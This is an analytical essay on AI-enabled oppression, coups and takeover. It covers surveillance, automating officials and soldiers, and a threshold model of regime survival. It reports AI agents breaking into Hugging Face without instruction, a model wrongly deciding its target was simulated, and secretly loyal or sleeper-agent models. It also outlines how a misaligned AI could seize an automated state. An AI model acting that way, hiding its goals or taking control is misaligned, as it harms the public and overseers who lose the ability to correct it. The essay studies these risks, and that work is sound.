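Location and purchase data can't easily show why someone did something. Two people who visit the same activist every week might be a fellow organiser and a piano teacher. To tell them apart automatically, software would need many examples of how opponents behave, but the police only have examples from opponents they have already caught. Those opponents were probably less careful than the rest, so software trained on them may miss the more careful ones. The data are therefore better for tracing a known opponent's contacts than for finding unknown opponents.

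Officials can also distort the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that local governments may hide unrest when their superiors want stability, or exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems have a reason to overstate how accurate those systems are. Direct access to phone records would let a ruler bypass some of these reports, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a threat.

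### How people adapt

Opponents also change their behaviour once they learn what the police are looking for. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare this to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government relies on it for control. People may invent new words if software flags the ones they use, or leave their phones at home if it tracks them. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and some Russian activists tried make-up designed to confuse facial recognition.

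Some of these tactics work better when many people use them. Leaving a phone at home on the night of a protest might look suspicious unless thousands of other people often do the same. On a visit to China, Pan noticed that most women outdoors were wearing sun masks that hid nearly all of their faces. She assumed that few of them were trying to avoid cameras, but anyone who was would have blended in.

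Evasion also makes it harder for a movement to grow. A slogan obscure enough to get past a censor may confuse potential recruits, and organisers who avoid phones can reach fewer people. Roberts warns that evasion also gives governments a reason to watch more closely, which leads to more evasion. Even an imperfect system can therefore help a ruler by keeping opponents few, slow and cautious.

### AI in citizens' hands

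Citizens, journalists and activists can use AI too. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation makes the optimistic case in *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026). He writes that dissidents can now build complex software in minutes or hours instead of weeks or months, and for $10 or $100 instead of $10,000 or $100,000. The foundation runs an "Agent Camp" to teach them how. Its AI programme mostly investigated how dictators used the technology until January 2026, but changed focus when OpenClaw, a free program that turns a chosen AI model into a personal assistant, became popular.

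These savings could matter most to groups with little money and few staff. Roberts suggests AI could replace some of the work of civil society organisations, which the Chinese government has largely suppressed. A few people could have AI agents search millions of official documents for signs of corruption, or for evidence for a court case against a local government. They would not need to hire researchers or hold meetings that police could break up.

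Activists still have to find a model they can safely use. A commercial service can cut them off, and any plans they send it end up on a company's computers. Open-weight models avoid this, and Gladstein reports that by May 2026 people could run a chatbot entirely on an iPhone. Users can also modify such models to remove political restrictions. But Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that many leading open models come from companies in authoritarian countries, and outsiders can't easily check them for hidden limits. Most people won't go to this trouble. Roberts expects most people in China to use whatever approved model is convenient, which makes censorship easier.

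In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel doubts that citizens will be able to use AI to check their government as effectively as the government uses it to monitor them. He argues that AI amplifies the assets and authority everyone already has, and the government starts with a monopoly on violence. If a ruler begins with 100 units of power and the opposition with one, multiplying both by ten leaves the ratio unchanged but widens the gap from 99 units to 990.

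Patel's argument is weaker if AI multiplies the opposition's power by more than the ruler's. It might do so for research, translation and publicity, because a security service has thousands of staff and an activist may have none. But AI doesn't give activists the power to arrest anyone. When they uncover corruption, they need a court, a newspaper or an electorate that can act on it. AI is therefore likely to help citizens least in countries where a ruler has dismantled these institutions. A list of opponents is also of little use to a ruler unless someone is willing to act on it.

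## Can AI replace the people a ruler depends on?

East Germany's secret police watched the population closely, but the government still lost control in 1989, partly because people stopped carrying out its threats. On 9 October, about 70,000 protesters marched through Leipzig, where the authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen. Some militiamen had refused to turn out, Berlin sent no clear order, and local commanders let the march go ahead. A month later, an official mistakenly announced that East Germans could travel abroad immediately, and crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall. Harald Jäger, the Stasi officer in charge of passport control at one crossing, repeatedly telephoned his superiors but got no usable order, and at about 11.30 p.m. he had his men open the barrier.

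Jäger could already see the crowd, so more cameras would not have helped. The government needed someone willing to disperse the crowd. A government that can't count on its own guards has little use for better information about its opponents. Refusal was only one cause of the collapse, since the economy was also failing and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

### Loyal or competent?

A ruler's own side can be more dangerous than the public. From the end of the Second World War to the late 1980s, autocrats most often lost power in coups by rivals inside the regime, as Steven Feldstein points out in an interview published by the Human Rights Foundation.

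The people best placed to stage a coup are often the most capable. A general who wins wars has the soldiers' respect and knows how to plan an operation. A ruler can appoint a mediocre general instead, who is less likely to attempt a coup but more likely to lose the next war. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, writes that dictators have usually chosen loyalty, and that their states govern badly and can't handle crises as a result.

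In *The AI Autocrat* (2026), political scientist Seva Gunitsky and security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI offers rulers two ways out of the trade-off. Rulers could use it to watch capable subordinates so closely that none dares to shirk or plot, or to do the subordinates' jobs. Gunitsky calls these monitoring and substitution.

### Watching the officials

Officials are easier to watch than the public, because the government employs them and already holds their emails, pay records and schedules. According to Gunitsky, a Chinese system called Zero Trust cross-checked more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism.

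The software's alarms are also more reliable when the offence is common. Suppose that 1,000 of a ministry's 10,000 officials take bribes, and that software correctly classifies 99% of both corrupt and honest officials. It flags 990 corrupt officials and 90 honest ones, so about 92% of its alarms are correct. If the ruler is instead looking for five plotters, the software flags about all five, along with 100 innocent people. That is a poor result for a court, but a ruler who fears a coup might gladly dismiss all 105, about 1% of the staff, to remove the five plotters.

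Local governments began to roll back Zero Trust in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well for them to tolerate. A ruler can punish officials one at a time but still needs most of them, including those who operate the monitoring, to run the country.

Democracies also depend on officials whom politicians can't fully control. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), Stanford researcher Maria Nagawa calls civil servants a neglected source of democratic resilience. Because politicians never see everything civil servants do or think, civil servants can delay an abusive order, leak it or refuse to cooperate. Nagawa argues that AI is closing this gap in what politicians can see by merging records that used to be kept in separate systems.

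An official could leave a list of people to deport unprocessed for three weeks and blame a computer fault. Today her minister might believe her. Software that compared her login records and messages with her colleagues' work could show there was no fault.

This kind of monitoring works best against quiet resistance, which depends on staying hidden. It does less to prevent open refusal. Jäger opened the barrier in front of his own men, when nobody knew whether the government could punish him.

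### Replacing them

In March 2022, an editor at a Russian state television channel, Marina Ovsyannikova, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign opposing the invasion of Ukraine. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the state network RT, has since said that some of its presenters are AI-generated. Gunitsky quotes her explaining the appeal: "These anchors don't need a salary or insurance." She added that the police won't search their homes. But Ovsyannikova was an editor, so a channel that wanted to prevent another protest like hers would have to replace everyone who could interfere with a broadcast.

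Some governments have announced much larger plans. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are promises, and "operations" could mean little more than processing forms. The US federal government listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in April 2026, 70% more than in the Biden administration's last list, as Sanders and Schneier reported in the Guardian.

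So far, AI has mostly taken over parts of jobs. The head of Russia's Investigative Committee says its software now processes terabytes of video and has identified hundreds of suspects, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. The software replaces many hours of watching footage, but investigators still decide what to do about the suspects.

Boaz Barak's tax agency example, from Windows on Theory, shows how much power a ruler could gain by automating only desk work. AI agents ordered to investigate the leaders' political enemies would compare tax returns with bank records, find discrepancies and write letters. This work doesn't require exceptional intelligence, and Barak thinks models in early 2026 could already largely do it. It doesn't require robots either, because banks and courts already act on the agency's paperwork.

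American officials have faced such an order. In September 1972, President Nixon's lawyer gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the tax agency, a list of nearly 500 supporters and staff of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and then locked the list in his safe.

An AI agent might not know that there was anything to refuse. Suppose the agency audits a million people a year and adds 10,000 of the president's opponents. Each agent receives one file, and 99 files in 100 have nothing to do with politics. A human auditor with an opponent's file might recognise the name, or hear at lunch that colleagues had similar cases. Barak argues that a language model starts each task without the context a person gets from going home and reading the news. Developers could train models to refuse illegitimate orders, but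 each of these orders looks legitimate on its own. The abuse would show up only in the totals, if someone independent could compare audit rates for opponents and everyone else.

Cheap AI labour may also tempt rulers to make rules they couldn't have enforced before. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in 2026, forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law so broad. AI could certainly search messages and school records for violations, but it is much less clear who would deal with all the parents it identified.

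### The last mile

In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), Harvard researcher Jie (Jason) Lian's central objection to fears about AI surveillance is that "seeing is not enforcing", because rulers still depend on coercion and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Global Voices writes that tyranny in Africa used to require prisons, informants and secret police, but increasingly arrives as software. Software can do some of an informant's work, but a government still needs prisons and guards to lock people up.

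A ruler can impose some punishments without sending anyone to the victim's door, such as freezing a bank account, cancelling a passport or blocking the sale of a train ticket. These penalties can ruin a person's life, and they may be enough against someone who acts alone. They are less useful against a crowd that has already filled the main square, the situation in which rulers have most often needed soldiers.

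Georgetown Security Studies Review's *democracy dies in data centers* predicts that AI will automate violence as well as surveillance. Of the machines that could replace soldiers, drones have come furthest. By 2025 they were one of the main causes of casualties in Ukraine, although people still piloted most of them. Windows on Theory explains that militaries want autonomous drones mainly because an enemy can't jam a drone that steers itself. Such a drone has to carry its own small AI model rather than rely on a large general-purpose one in a data centre, so progress in armed drones doesn't depend on superintelligence. As of March 2026, large models were reportedly helping people choose targets in the war in Iran, with people still making the decisions.

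Even with human pilots, drones could ease the last-mile problem. A few dozen operators in a distant building can threaten a crowd that once took a regiment to disperse. A ruler can choose those operators for loyalty, and they don't have to face their neighbours across a barrier. However, drones can only kill or frighten people. They can't search a flat or run a prison. A ruler who relied on them would have to kill in situations where police could have made arrests, and killing protesters can bring more people onto the streets.

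Robots that could make arrests are much further off. Police have mainly used robots to handle bombs, patrol and look inside buildings. Forethought cites a rough 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could reduce to less than $1. At those rates, guarding one post around the clock would cost about $158,000 a year now and under $9,000 with mass production. But Forethought also says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks, and a robot can't replace a police officer until it can restrain a struggling person.

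### Who looks after the machines?

Automation also makes rulers depend on new people. Someone has to build, repair and retrain the systems, and Gunitsky argues that this work is too technical for a ruler to judge. He and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that was supposed to protect emperors and ended up selling the throne. Engineers who run a surveillance system help decide which threats the ruler hears about. During a revolt like the Wagner mercenaries' march on Moscow in 2023, they could delay alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail, and the ruler might never learn that it was deliberate.

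Russia's treatment of its programmers suggests that rulers understand the problem. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine, the government let them defer conscription, exempted their companies from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. It later excused IT workers from mobilisation. Gunitsky thinks the government had to keep the whole pool of talent because it couldn't know which few engineers it would need.

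This is good evidence that engineers can bargain for privileges. It doesn't show that they would use their position against a ruler, and well-paid engineers with a lot to lose may be among the most loyal people in the country. Rulers can also have rival teams check each other, as many have done with security forces. But an engineer's sabotage can look like an ordinary fault, which makes it safer to attempt and harder to deter than a soldier's public refusal to shoot.

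AI that maintained itself would remove this weakness. Gunitsky doesn't expect it in the foreseeable future, though a prominent AI researcher he spoke to thought it would come soon. The evidence from 2026 falls between these two views. METR found that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's work but could not yet independently make major contributions to the most important parts of model training. Keeping a surveillance network running is easier than training a leading model, and coding agents can already do much of the routine repair work. A ruler may therefore soon need far fewer engineers, but each one who remains would have more control over the system, and a smaller team could conspire more easily.

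A ruler with no engineers would also have nobody to check what the AI was doing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outside experts had to work out what had happened.

Most autocracies will depend on foreigners to run their AI. Gunitsky points out that few of these governments can build advanced AI, so they will have to rent it. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the large data centre central to the UAE's plans. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A country whose tax office or police relied on those models would have lost access to them for more than two weeks.

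Rulers have often preferred foreign guards, because outsiders have no local faction to support. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor's company half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. A foreign AI supplier is similarly unlikely to join a domestic plot against the ruler, but its own government could order it to leave.

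Rulers can get around this with open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded, and work like the tax agency's doesn't need the best AI. Rulers can also buy from one another. *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* (Dergacheva, 2026) describes a growing trade of this kind. Rulers still depend on chips and technical help, but these take longer to cut off than an online service. So foreign suppliers have much less leverage over a ruler who is content with last year's AI than over one who wants the newest.

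### How small steps can create a threshold

If a ruler automates enforcement a little at a time, it might seem that the danger should also grow a little at a time. A simple model shows why it might not. Suppose that in a crisis a regime survives only if enough of its orders are carried out:

a + (1 − a)q ≥ r

Here, a is the share of enforcement that machines do, q is the share of human enforcers who obey, and r is the share of orders that the regime needs carried out. The model assumes that machines always obey. For example, a regime might need 70% of its orders carried out (r = 0.7) when only 40% of its human enforcers obey (q = 0.4).

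| Automated share (a) | Done by machines | Done by people who obey | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Regime falls |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 | Regime falls |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 | Regime falls |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Regime holds |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.76 | Regime holds |

Automating the first 40% doesn't save the regime, but automating another 10% does. Someone who watched the early stages could reasonably conclude that the technology made no difference to whether the government survived. The tipping point is at:

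a = (r − q) ÷ (1 − q)

With these numbers, the tipping point is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. If closer surveillance of the police raises the share who obey from 40% to 50%, the tipping point falls to 0.4. The two ways out that Gunitsky and Schneier describe therefore reinforce each other, and neither has to be complete.

The model's biggest simplification is treating all enforcement as interchangeable. Suppose instead that every order passes through three equal stages: finding the suspect, preparing the case and making the arrest. If machines do the first two stages and people make the arrests, then a is two-thirds, and the formula gives a total of 0.8, enough for the regime to hold. But only 40% of the arrests happen, so the regime falls. Because of this last-mile problem, the regime's survival depends on whether AI can do the tasks that people are most likely to refuse, which are often the hardest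 to automate.

The assumption that machines always obey is also doubtful. If the engineers at a half-automated regime shut the machines down, only the 20% from obedient people remains, half of what the regime could have counted on without automation. Automation can protect a ruler against mutinous soldiers while making a strike by a few engineers far more dangerous.

In a real crisis, q would also change. Soldiers watch each other, so one unit's refusal can lead to another's, and obedience can collapse within hours. A ruler could raise q by automating the least loyal units first, but people who expect a machine to replace them might rebel while they still can. The required share, r, also changes with the size of the crowd, which early arrests may limit and shooting may double. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the model can show that a threshold is possible but not where a real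 government would reach it.

### Seizing power with almost nobody's help

People who want to seize power also need others to obey them. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet Union, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Forethought argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without this obedience, including in an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

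The formula shows why partial automation could be enough. If no soldier will join the plot, q is zero, so a must be at least r. For a coup, r can be small. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If 5% of an army would be enough, a group that controlled an automated 5% could act without any human soldiers, as long as the other 95% stood aside.

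Forethought describes three ways this could happen. In the most open, leaders make AI systems in the government or army obey one person or a small group (*singular loyalty*). Nobody has to plan a coup at the outset. In one scenario, a country rushes to buy military robots during a dispute with a rival. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which comes first when the two conflict. If the head of state then gives an illegal order, some of the robots will obey it.

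An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to serve the army or the public but secretly works for someone else. Forethought worries most about a company chief who has replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI. The chief tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, that generation does the same to its successor, and years later the army buys drones designed by one of their descendants. Inspecting the drones might come too late, because the AI that helped build them would have long been hiding its purpose.

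With *exclusive access*, a few people have AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They might use it to hack an army's robots, build a secret force of drones, or win elections and then remove the limits on their power. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if the system used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. The company's chief executive could then command a larger workforce than any government has.

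Forethought assumes AI more capable than the top human experts in all three cases, and says that singular and secret loyalties also require institutions to use AI in important roles. But the three cases probably don't all require equally capable AI.

| Route | What the AI must be able to do | How far beyond the AI of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty, officials | Process files, write orders and select targets for investigation | Little or none for some agencies, if Barak is right |
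| Singular loyalty, soldiers | Control robots or drones that can replace troops | Well beyond it for most tasks, less so for drones |
| Secret loyalty | Do a trusted job while hiding its real purpose from expert auditors | Probably well beyond it |
| Exclusive access | Outdo the best human experts and every rival's AI | Furthest beyond it, and the lead must last |

Secret loyalties are the hardest to assess, because a successful one would leave no evidence. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. In April 2025, Forethought judged this kind of deception to be basic, easy to discover, and hard to plant unnoticed in a prominent model. Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do. One advantage may be that plotters have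 to hide their changes at every stage of training and testing, and a single discovery can expose them. This helps less if the plotter runs the company and decides who can inspect its models.

Exclusive access depends more on how far a model is ahead of its rivals than on how good it is. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws, and offered it only to selected companies. This resembled the concentration Forethought fears, but as Schneier noted in the Guardian, the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, was about as capable. A lead of a few weeks or months gives plotters little time, unless AI is improving itself fast enough to leave every rival far behind in that time.

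In that case, a coup would look much like an AI takeover. In Forethought's summary of its report, both begin with people developing superhuman AI and end with that AI seizing power. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned and acts for itself, while in a coup, a small group controls the AI and takes power.

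## How can one risk lead to the other?

A ruler who replaces officials and soldiers with AI no longer has to worry that they will refuse an order. But if the AI stops obeying, those officials and soldiers are no longer there to resist it. Cheaper oppression could therefore make an AI takeover easier. The two risks are linked in at least three other ways: people may lose influence once nobody needs their work, governments may race to build advanced AI before a rival does, and engineers may succeed in making AI obey whoever controls it.

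### Taking over an automated state

A common objection to takeover scenarios is that AI has no body. In *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, Amodei calls this the best counterargument to his own fears. He replies that AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or build its own robots. It might not need machines, since people often act on behalf of someone they have never met.

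Suppose a government lets AI command police drones, freeze bank accounts and issue arrest warrants. To save time, it stops requiring officials to approve each order, and banks and prisons get used to acting on whatever instructions arrive. A misaligned AI could then take control of the system if the model running it was misaligned all along, if an update replaced that model with a misaligned one, or if an AI elsewhere broke in. In each case, the orders would come through the usual channels, so the banks and prisons would have no obvious reason to question them.

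*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* warns that anyone with privileged access to AI in government and law enforcement could overwhelm the institutions that normally prevent abuse. That warning is about people, but an AI system with the same access could do this too.

Automating the state lowers the level of capability an AI needs to take over. The superintelligence MIRI fears could invent its own weapons and would gain little from a government's drones. A weaker AI couldn't build an army, but it might be able to take over an army of machines that people had already built.

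How far the threshold falls depends partly on how many models the state uses. Suppose an AI needs to control half of a country's enforcement to hold power, and machines do 60% of it. If one model runs all the machines and is misaligned, it already controls enough. If three unrelated models run 20% each and one is misaligned, it would have to gain control of both the others. A ruler who worries about plots has reason to divide control like this, but a single system is probably cheaper and easier to command.

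No AI system has taken over any part of a government. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents will break into an organisation's computers without being told to, but they were looking for information about a test. The automated state is also mostly a forecast. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce in the military, government and private companies within 20 years. The least certain step, which all takeover arguments share, is that an AI would seek lasting control. Automating the state doesn't make that more likely, but it would leave fewer obstacles to an AI that did.

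### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit writes that we should expect these systems to serve people less well once human thinking is no longer useful to them.

Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they produce food and houses because workers spend those wages on them. If AI does the same work for less, firms that keep their workers lose business to firms that replace them. As people's share of income shrinks, they have less influence over what the economy produces.

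Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and staff offices. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work. If half the workforce went on strike, the government would lose about 40% of its revenue. If AI companies paid most of the tax and workers only 10%, the same strike would cost it about 5%, and it would have much less reason to give the strikers what they wanted.

*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, compares such a government to an oil state, which gets more of its revenue from oil than from its citizens' work. The comparison suggests a loss of political influence more than a loss of income, since Gulf monarchies have given their citizens generous subsidies and public jobs but little say in government. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive if they are in place before the money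 arrives.

According to the cultural part of the argument, a belief that stopped its followers from working or raising children would usually have died out with them. But if AI does the work and produces most of what people read and watch, a belief can harm people and still spread. People might even come to think it is right to hand power to AI.

*Polarization by Design* (2025) models one connection between culture and the state, in which leaders who need majority approval can pay to change what people want. AI makes this cheaper. To pass a policy, a leader has to win over more than 40% of the population if 90% oppose it, but just over 1% if 51% oppose it. A leader who may want to change course later therefore benefits from a closely divided public. In the model, cheaper persuasion pushes a society with one dominant elite towards division more quickly. Competition between elites can reverse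 this, because each has reason to build a consensus that shuts out its rivals.

The economic part of the process has barely begun. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calls AI's economic effects disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable differ widely. But it also finds that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital.

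### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique published online, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Even if AI did all the work, people would still own the machines and receive the income, which they could have AI invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages heavily and give the money to people.

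Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. People who live on dividends or benefits would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Money can also belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue for His Majesty, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it.

Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since their opponents beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II. If AI gained power in the same way, it would look more like an ordinary takeover.

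The two sides also disagree about culture. The critic expects people with money to keep control of it, because they are the audience and can reject what harms them. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what the audience wants. He claims that people with very little money, running anonymous accounts from India and Pakistan, have influenced American politics and even Elon Musk's views. The critic points out that people would own the AI systems producing culture, whereas Musk doesn't own those account holders.

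The people at the top would be the hardest to disempower. According to the critic, a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If they had truthful AI, it would warn them that they were losing control, and they are few enough to agree on a response. Kulveit thinks this overstates how much such people control even now, because the head of a large institution often serves it more than directs it. An AI aligned with the US government as an institution might leave the government's leaders approving decisions they had no real part in making.

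If the process is slow, people might also be able to correct it along the way. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. The critic adds that millions of AIs could work on alignment research in the meantime. These AIs would either fix the problem or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, and the second case is the familiar danger of AI takeover.

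Kulveit calls some of these answers a "shell game". People who worry about the economy expect the state to redistribute income. Those who worry about the state expect culture and democratic institutions to restrain it, and those who worry about culture rely on the economy or the state. Each system could compensate for failures in another, but not if all of them are weakening for the same reason.

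The critic guesses that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That guess points to the weakest part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, their explanation of why the last few powerful people would lose influence. They explain much better why ordinary people would. The oppression account needs only the part about ordinary people, since a government that can do without its citizens' work has less to lose by repressing them. Kulveit also thinks that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely.

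### Carvalho's version

Carvalho, an Oxford economist, describes a similar danger but expects a small human elite to stay in charge. His account is an essay about an unlikely worst case, without a formal model.

The process begins with AI companies absorbing other industries. Once a firm has cut its staff and reorganised around AI, its AI supplier can raise prices and take much of the profit. The elite then no longer needs everyone else. Carvalho points out that unrest used to threaten European elites' production as well as their safety, but workers whom AI has replaced can't disrupt production by striking. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this loss of leverage would lower the cost of repression (κ) even if surveillance got no cheaper.

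Taxing the elite could also become harder. Carvalho imagines a wealthy family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which grow the family's food and clean its houses. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so there are few transactions left to tax.

He adds a process, largely unrelated to politics, that makes people less capable. Suppose an AI program improves from beating half of human coders to beating 85%, and some students decide that coding isn't worth learning. The next generation of coders is worse, so the same program now beats 95% of them, and firms have more reason to use it. Children also learn skills and work habits from the adults around them, which could spread the decline. AI could then overtake people partly because people were becoming less capable.

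Carvalho explains more clearly than Kulveit who benefits, but his argument assumes that the elite have broadly similar interests. In a formal model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, their interests differ. Oligarchs who produce luxuries favour policies that sustain a middle class, while those who produce necessities are more inclined to support automation with little redistribution. Carvalho's self-sufficient family would escape this conflict because it wouldn't need customers. It is hard to believe that any one family could be self-sufficient, since it would still need chips, minerals and medicines, but Carvalho allows that elite families might trade with each other.

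### Racing against a rival

Fear of superintelligence could encourage oppression even if nobody ever builds it. A government that thinks a rival is close to building it has reason to hurry its own developers. Carvalho expects such a government to exempt them from laws on land use, energy, copyright and data protection, and to finance a few favoured companies. Carvalho also expects it to guard them against theft so closely that the industry merges with the security services. Weaker data protection and closer ties to the security services would make surveillance easier.

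The United States has taken some steps in this direction. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. The next day, the White House hosted the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion joint venture to build AI infrastructure.

A race also leaves less time for safety. Suppose one country's developers are six months ahead. They could spend nearly six months on extra tests and still finish first. They lose that time if a rival steals their model, or if they wrongly believe the rival has caught up. Companies face the same pressure from each other, since safety research and safeguards take time and money that a competitor can save.

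Rivalry can also give governments new powers at home. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) points out that states have historically expanded their authority during crises, bypassing the usual democratic checks. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress let US agencies collect records "relevant" to an investigation. Patel writes that the NSA used this power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, arguing that some might be useful one day.

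Patel thinks the Pentagon similarly stretched the law in its dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, using a 2018 power meant to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of American military equipment. It had also threatened to use a law from the Korean War.

It is harder to show that fear of superintelligence in particular leads to repression. The NSA was responding to terrorism, and Chinese police bought facial recognition after local unrest. Carvalho thinks Western governments would push AI forward even without a rival, because they need economic growth to pay for pensions and health care. A race may therefore mostly give governments a better excuse for what they already wanted to do.

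Fear of oppression can also speed up the race to build superintelligence. One argument for beating China is that free societies must be able to defend themselves against an AI-powered tyranny. Patel asks whether the United States is racing China only to adopt the worst parts of its system. Repression can help AI developers more directly, too. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies released more software after winning police contracts.

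### Whom should AI obey?

If engineers solved alignment and AI systems did exactly what their operators intended, an AI takeover would become much less likely, but rulers would gain what Patel calls an army of extremely obedient employees. This raises the question of whom or what AI should be aligned to, which Patel thinks people have hardly discussed.

Partly successful alignment might be enough for a ruler. An AI tax auditor that follows 95% of its orders would still be very useful, and its failures wouldn't bring down the government. An AI capable of taking over the world would have to be safe almost every time. Alignment could therefore become good enough for oppression well before it is good enough to prevent a takeover.

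Patel cites the East German border guards and Stanislav Petrov as examples of people whose disobedience prevented disaster. Petrov was a Soviet officer whose instruments indicated in 1983 that the United States had launched five missiles. He judged it a false alarm and broke protocol by not alerting his superiors, whereas a perfectly obedient AI would have passed the warning on.

An AI that trusted its own judgement could also be wrong, as Mythos 5 was when it decided its target was simulated. Each answer to Patel's question protects against some dangers but not others.

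| Whom or what the AI obeys | What this helps to prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The head of government | AI acting on its own or for a company | Nobody refuses an abusive order |
| The company that built it | A government using it without limits | The company can disable or redirect an army |
| The law | Plainly illegal orders | Rulers can change the law or interpret it in secret |
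| Its own sense of right and wrong | Abusive orders from anyone | If its values are wrong, it may resist correction |

Patel has some sympathy for governments that don't want to depend on a company's judgement. If he had been defence secretary, he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms, because an army can't let a supplier switch off technology it relies on. But he objects to the government punishing the company instead of buying elsewhere. In September 2026 a divided federal appeals court upheld the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

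Obeying "the government" is also ambiguous, as Kulveit points out, because an AI could be aligned with the state as an institution or with the president personally. Aligning it with the president would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

One compromise is an AI that can refuse an order but does nothing else to stop it. It might decline to compile a list of protesters, but it would not leak the request or sabotage the government's computers. Even if its judgement were poor, it would pose little risk of a takeover. Patel likes Amodei's suggestion that companies give their models different constitutions (documents that set out how a model should behave) and let users choose between them. That would stop any one company or government from deciding how everybody's AI behaves. But a government is a user too, and it could choose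 the most obedient model or modify an open-weight one that refused.

Successful alignment therefore leads to oppression only if a ruler decides whom the AI obeys, and this is the least certain step. Courts, legislatures and competing companies may share control even if alignment succeeds, and Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can at least try to set limits.

### Which harms belong to both accounts?

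Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that an AI-enabled coup is one of several forms humanity's disempowerment could take. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says that some of the same dynamics could help either misaligned AI or the people controlling AI take power. Someone with no power in either case might find it hard to see the difference.

| Harm | AI takeover | Oppression by people |
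|---|---|---|
| Most people lose political influence | Yes | Yes |
| Automated police or soldiers enforce orders that people would refuse | Possible | Possible |
| The new order becomes permanent | Yes, by definition | Possible |
| Rulers and company chiefs lose power too | Yes | No, at least as a group |
| Everyone dies | Possible | Very unlikely to be anyone's aim |
| Police use existing AI to find and arrest opponents | Not needed | Already happening |
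| People censor themselves because someone may be watching | Not needed | Already happening |

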